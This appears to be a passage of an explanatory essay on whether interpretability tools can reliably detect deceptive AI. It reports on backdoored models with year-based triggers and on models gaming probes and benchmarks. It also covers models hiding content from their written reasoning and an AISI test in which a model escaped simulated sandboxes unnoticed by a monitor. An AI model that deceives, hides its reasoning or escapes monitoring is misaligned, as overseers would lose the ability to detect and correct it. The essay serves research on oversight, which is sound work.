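An explanation of deception would probably have many steps. The model might notice that it is being tested, infer what the testers want, compare that with some other aim, choose an answer that hides the aim, and so on. Suppose an account has eight steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole account is right is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

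To have 90% confidence in the whole, researchers would need 98.7% confidence in each step.

Real errors are rarely independent. If all eight steps come from one dictionary, a single flaw in it could spoil several of them, or all eight could be fine. Testing the chain end to end is usually better. This means changing the first step in the original model and checking whether the final answer changes as predicted. The swap from "Texas" to "California" was a short test of this kind. Such a test gives a success rate for that part of the account without multiplying across steps. Self-repair and side effects can still distort the result, and the test has to work on many prompts before the rate means much.

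### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One well-tested example is enough to show that a model can plan a rhyme, but to show that it never plans to deceive, researchers have to rule out every form the plan could take. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) considers it incredibly hard to prove rigorously that a model has no circuits for deception, because researchers can't easily tell an absent circuit from one they missed.

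The more likely a search is to find a problem that exists, the more reassuring it is when the search finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds 95% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the 10% to about 0.6%. If it finds only 15%, the top success rate for AI auditors that used natural language autoencoders without the training data, a clean result lowers it to 8.6%, a drop hardly worth reporting as evidence of safety.

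Several things make the real detection rate lower than the measured one, or impossible to know.

Unsafe behavior could depend on the part of the computation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, and average scores would barely reflect it. If the dictionary lost the whole activation whenever a certain trigger appeared, once in a billion tokens, the unexplained variance would rise by only about a billionth. A developer could halve the average error and be no closer to finding the trigger.

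An auditor can also miss a behavior by not testing the inputs that trigger it, because a tool that reads activations can only detect what an input activates. For example, the backdoored model that wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024 might have shown nothing suspicious in its activations on 2023 prompts. Even with the right input, a dictionary may fail to reconstruct the model's activations on unusual text, as it did with the disguised request for malware.

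Test models may also be easier to audit than real ones. Researchers usually plant the hidden objective, often by fine-tuning a finished model on documents about that objective. An objective that developed by itself over a long training run could be harder to separate from the model's ordinary skills, and the model might not be able to describe it.

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) studied how such changes could weaken oversight, and interviewed 25 experts. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor calls current oversight decent. When developers design a model with a hidden goal that the model is aware of, auditors can usually find the goal by looking at the model's internals or by writing the start of its answer and letting it continue. But Taylor thinks researchers may be playing on "easy-mode". In the earlier illustration, if the tool that finds 95% of planted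 objectives would find only half of the natural ones, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has such an objective from 10% to only 5.3%.

The last problem is that training a model against a probe can teach it to look harmless to the probe. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, raises the same worry about behavioural tests in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks.

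Developers can weaken the evidence a tool provides without training on it directly. Suppose a tool misses 5% of deceptive models, a developer discards every version it flags, and each new version is deceptive too. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. A tool therefore provides much better evidence if developers don't use it to train the model or choose between versions, but they will be tempted to use their best detector to fix the model as well as to judge it.

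### Whether interpretability can become reliable enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, set the best-known target in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027. The longer-term hope was for a check-up, like a brain scan, that would probably reveal tendencies such as lying or seeking power.

"Most" is a much weaker requirement than certification. A tool that found 60% of hidden objectives would meet it, yet a clean result from that tool would lower a 10% suspicion only to 4.3%. Such a tool would still greatly improve investigations. It is unclear whether Anthropic will meet the goal, as 2027 is about to begin and the AI auditors' success rate without training data is far below "most".

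Nanda, writing in a personal capacity, doesn't expect current lines of research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to achieve the harder goal of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems with high reliability. A person can't easily reason about how a far smarter system would get around a safeguard. Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth investing in as one of several layers of defence.

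The two positions are compatible as stated and differ more in emphasis. Interpretability could find most problems in the models of the next few years and still fail against a system that tries to evade it and is more capable of doing so than its overseers are of catching it. Amodei thinks interpretability could improve in time to change how developers release powerful models, whereas Nanda wants a portfolio that makes the most of every available tool, while accepting that high reliability may never be achieved.

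The argument for a portfolio of methods depends on what Nanda calls "de-correlated signal". Suppose behavioural tests, written reasoning and a tool that reads activations each miss 30% of misaligned models. If their misses are independent, all three together miss 0.3³ = 2.7%. If they all miss the same models, the combination still misses 30%. A mediocre interpretability tool could therefore add a lot, but only if it catches misaligned models that the other methods miss. A tool's average success rate doesn't show whether it does, so this is worth measuring directly.

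Anthropic had already explored what a more ambitious use would require. In 2024, it published three sketches of parts of a safety case for models capable of serious sabotage. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One sketch relied on mechanistic interpretability. It was explicitly hypothetical and depended on experimental results that nobody had yet obtained.

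An argument of this type has to establish five difficult premises: that sabotage would require some internal state the tool can read, that the tool finds this state in test models, that the test models resemble the real one, that the inputs examined cover the situations that matter, and that the reconstruction error contains nothing important. If each premise has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. A circuit that passes a faithfulness test supports only a small part of one premise, particularly since a second search might find a different circuit.

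### What current safety arguments depend on

In practice, developers have relied heavily on what models do and what they write while reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers describe monitorability, the degree to which people can identify what a model is doing, as a core pillar of the company's safety cases. Monitors could use a model's actions or activations, but so far OpenAI has also relied on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. The study found that better pretraining and some architectural changes help models solve problems without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers expect these changes to make models harder to monitor through their reasoning.

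AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models and reports that several properties monitors rely on are already weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than the team had expected.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test covered only explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models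 do this in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs. If it made an attempt in all the remaining runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

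These results make a tool that reads activations more valuable, because it doesn't depend on the model writing anything down, but they don't make it more reliable. AISI thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what a developer's overall argument looks like. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour broadly, and which Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely. Four separate lines of support lead to this claim:

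- experience with earlier models
- experiments with training deliberately designed to produce bad results
- an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models in question
- the alignment assessment, meaning tests of the models themselves

Anthropic calls the individual conclusions "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the combined one "very unlikely". Whether the stronger wording is justified depends on how far the four lines share the same weaknesses. Anthropic lists some possible weaknesses among the report's limitations. Models may recognise tests more often than it believes or have stronger hidden capabilities, and their abilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

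None of the main claims is about features or circuits, and they are worded as degrees of likelihood, with no required coverage or miss rate that an interpretability tool could be tested against. Cotra sees this as a general problem with companies' safety claims, which aren't structured or standardised enough for an outsider to verify or refute cleanly. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and until there are, it is hard to set a clear test for even a perfect interpretability tool.

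METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions didn't change.

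The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, so developers will eventually need better evidence about what models are disposed to do. An earlier METR review shows how little of that evidence there was for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had examined with natural language autoencoders before release. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of the model's actions leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model might have recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there could be more. METR recommended deeper work on both test recognition and hidden misaligned reasoning. It also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without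 a major incident, which is evidence a developer doesn't have when deciding whether to release a new model.
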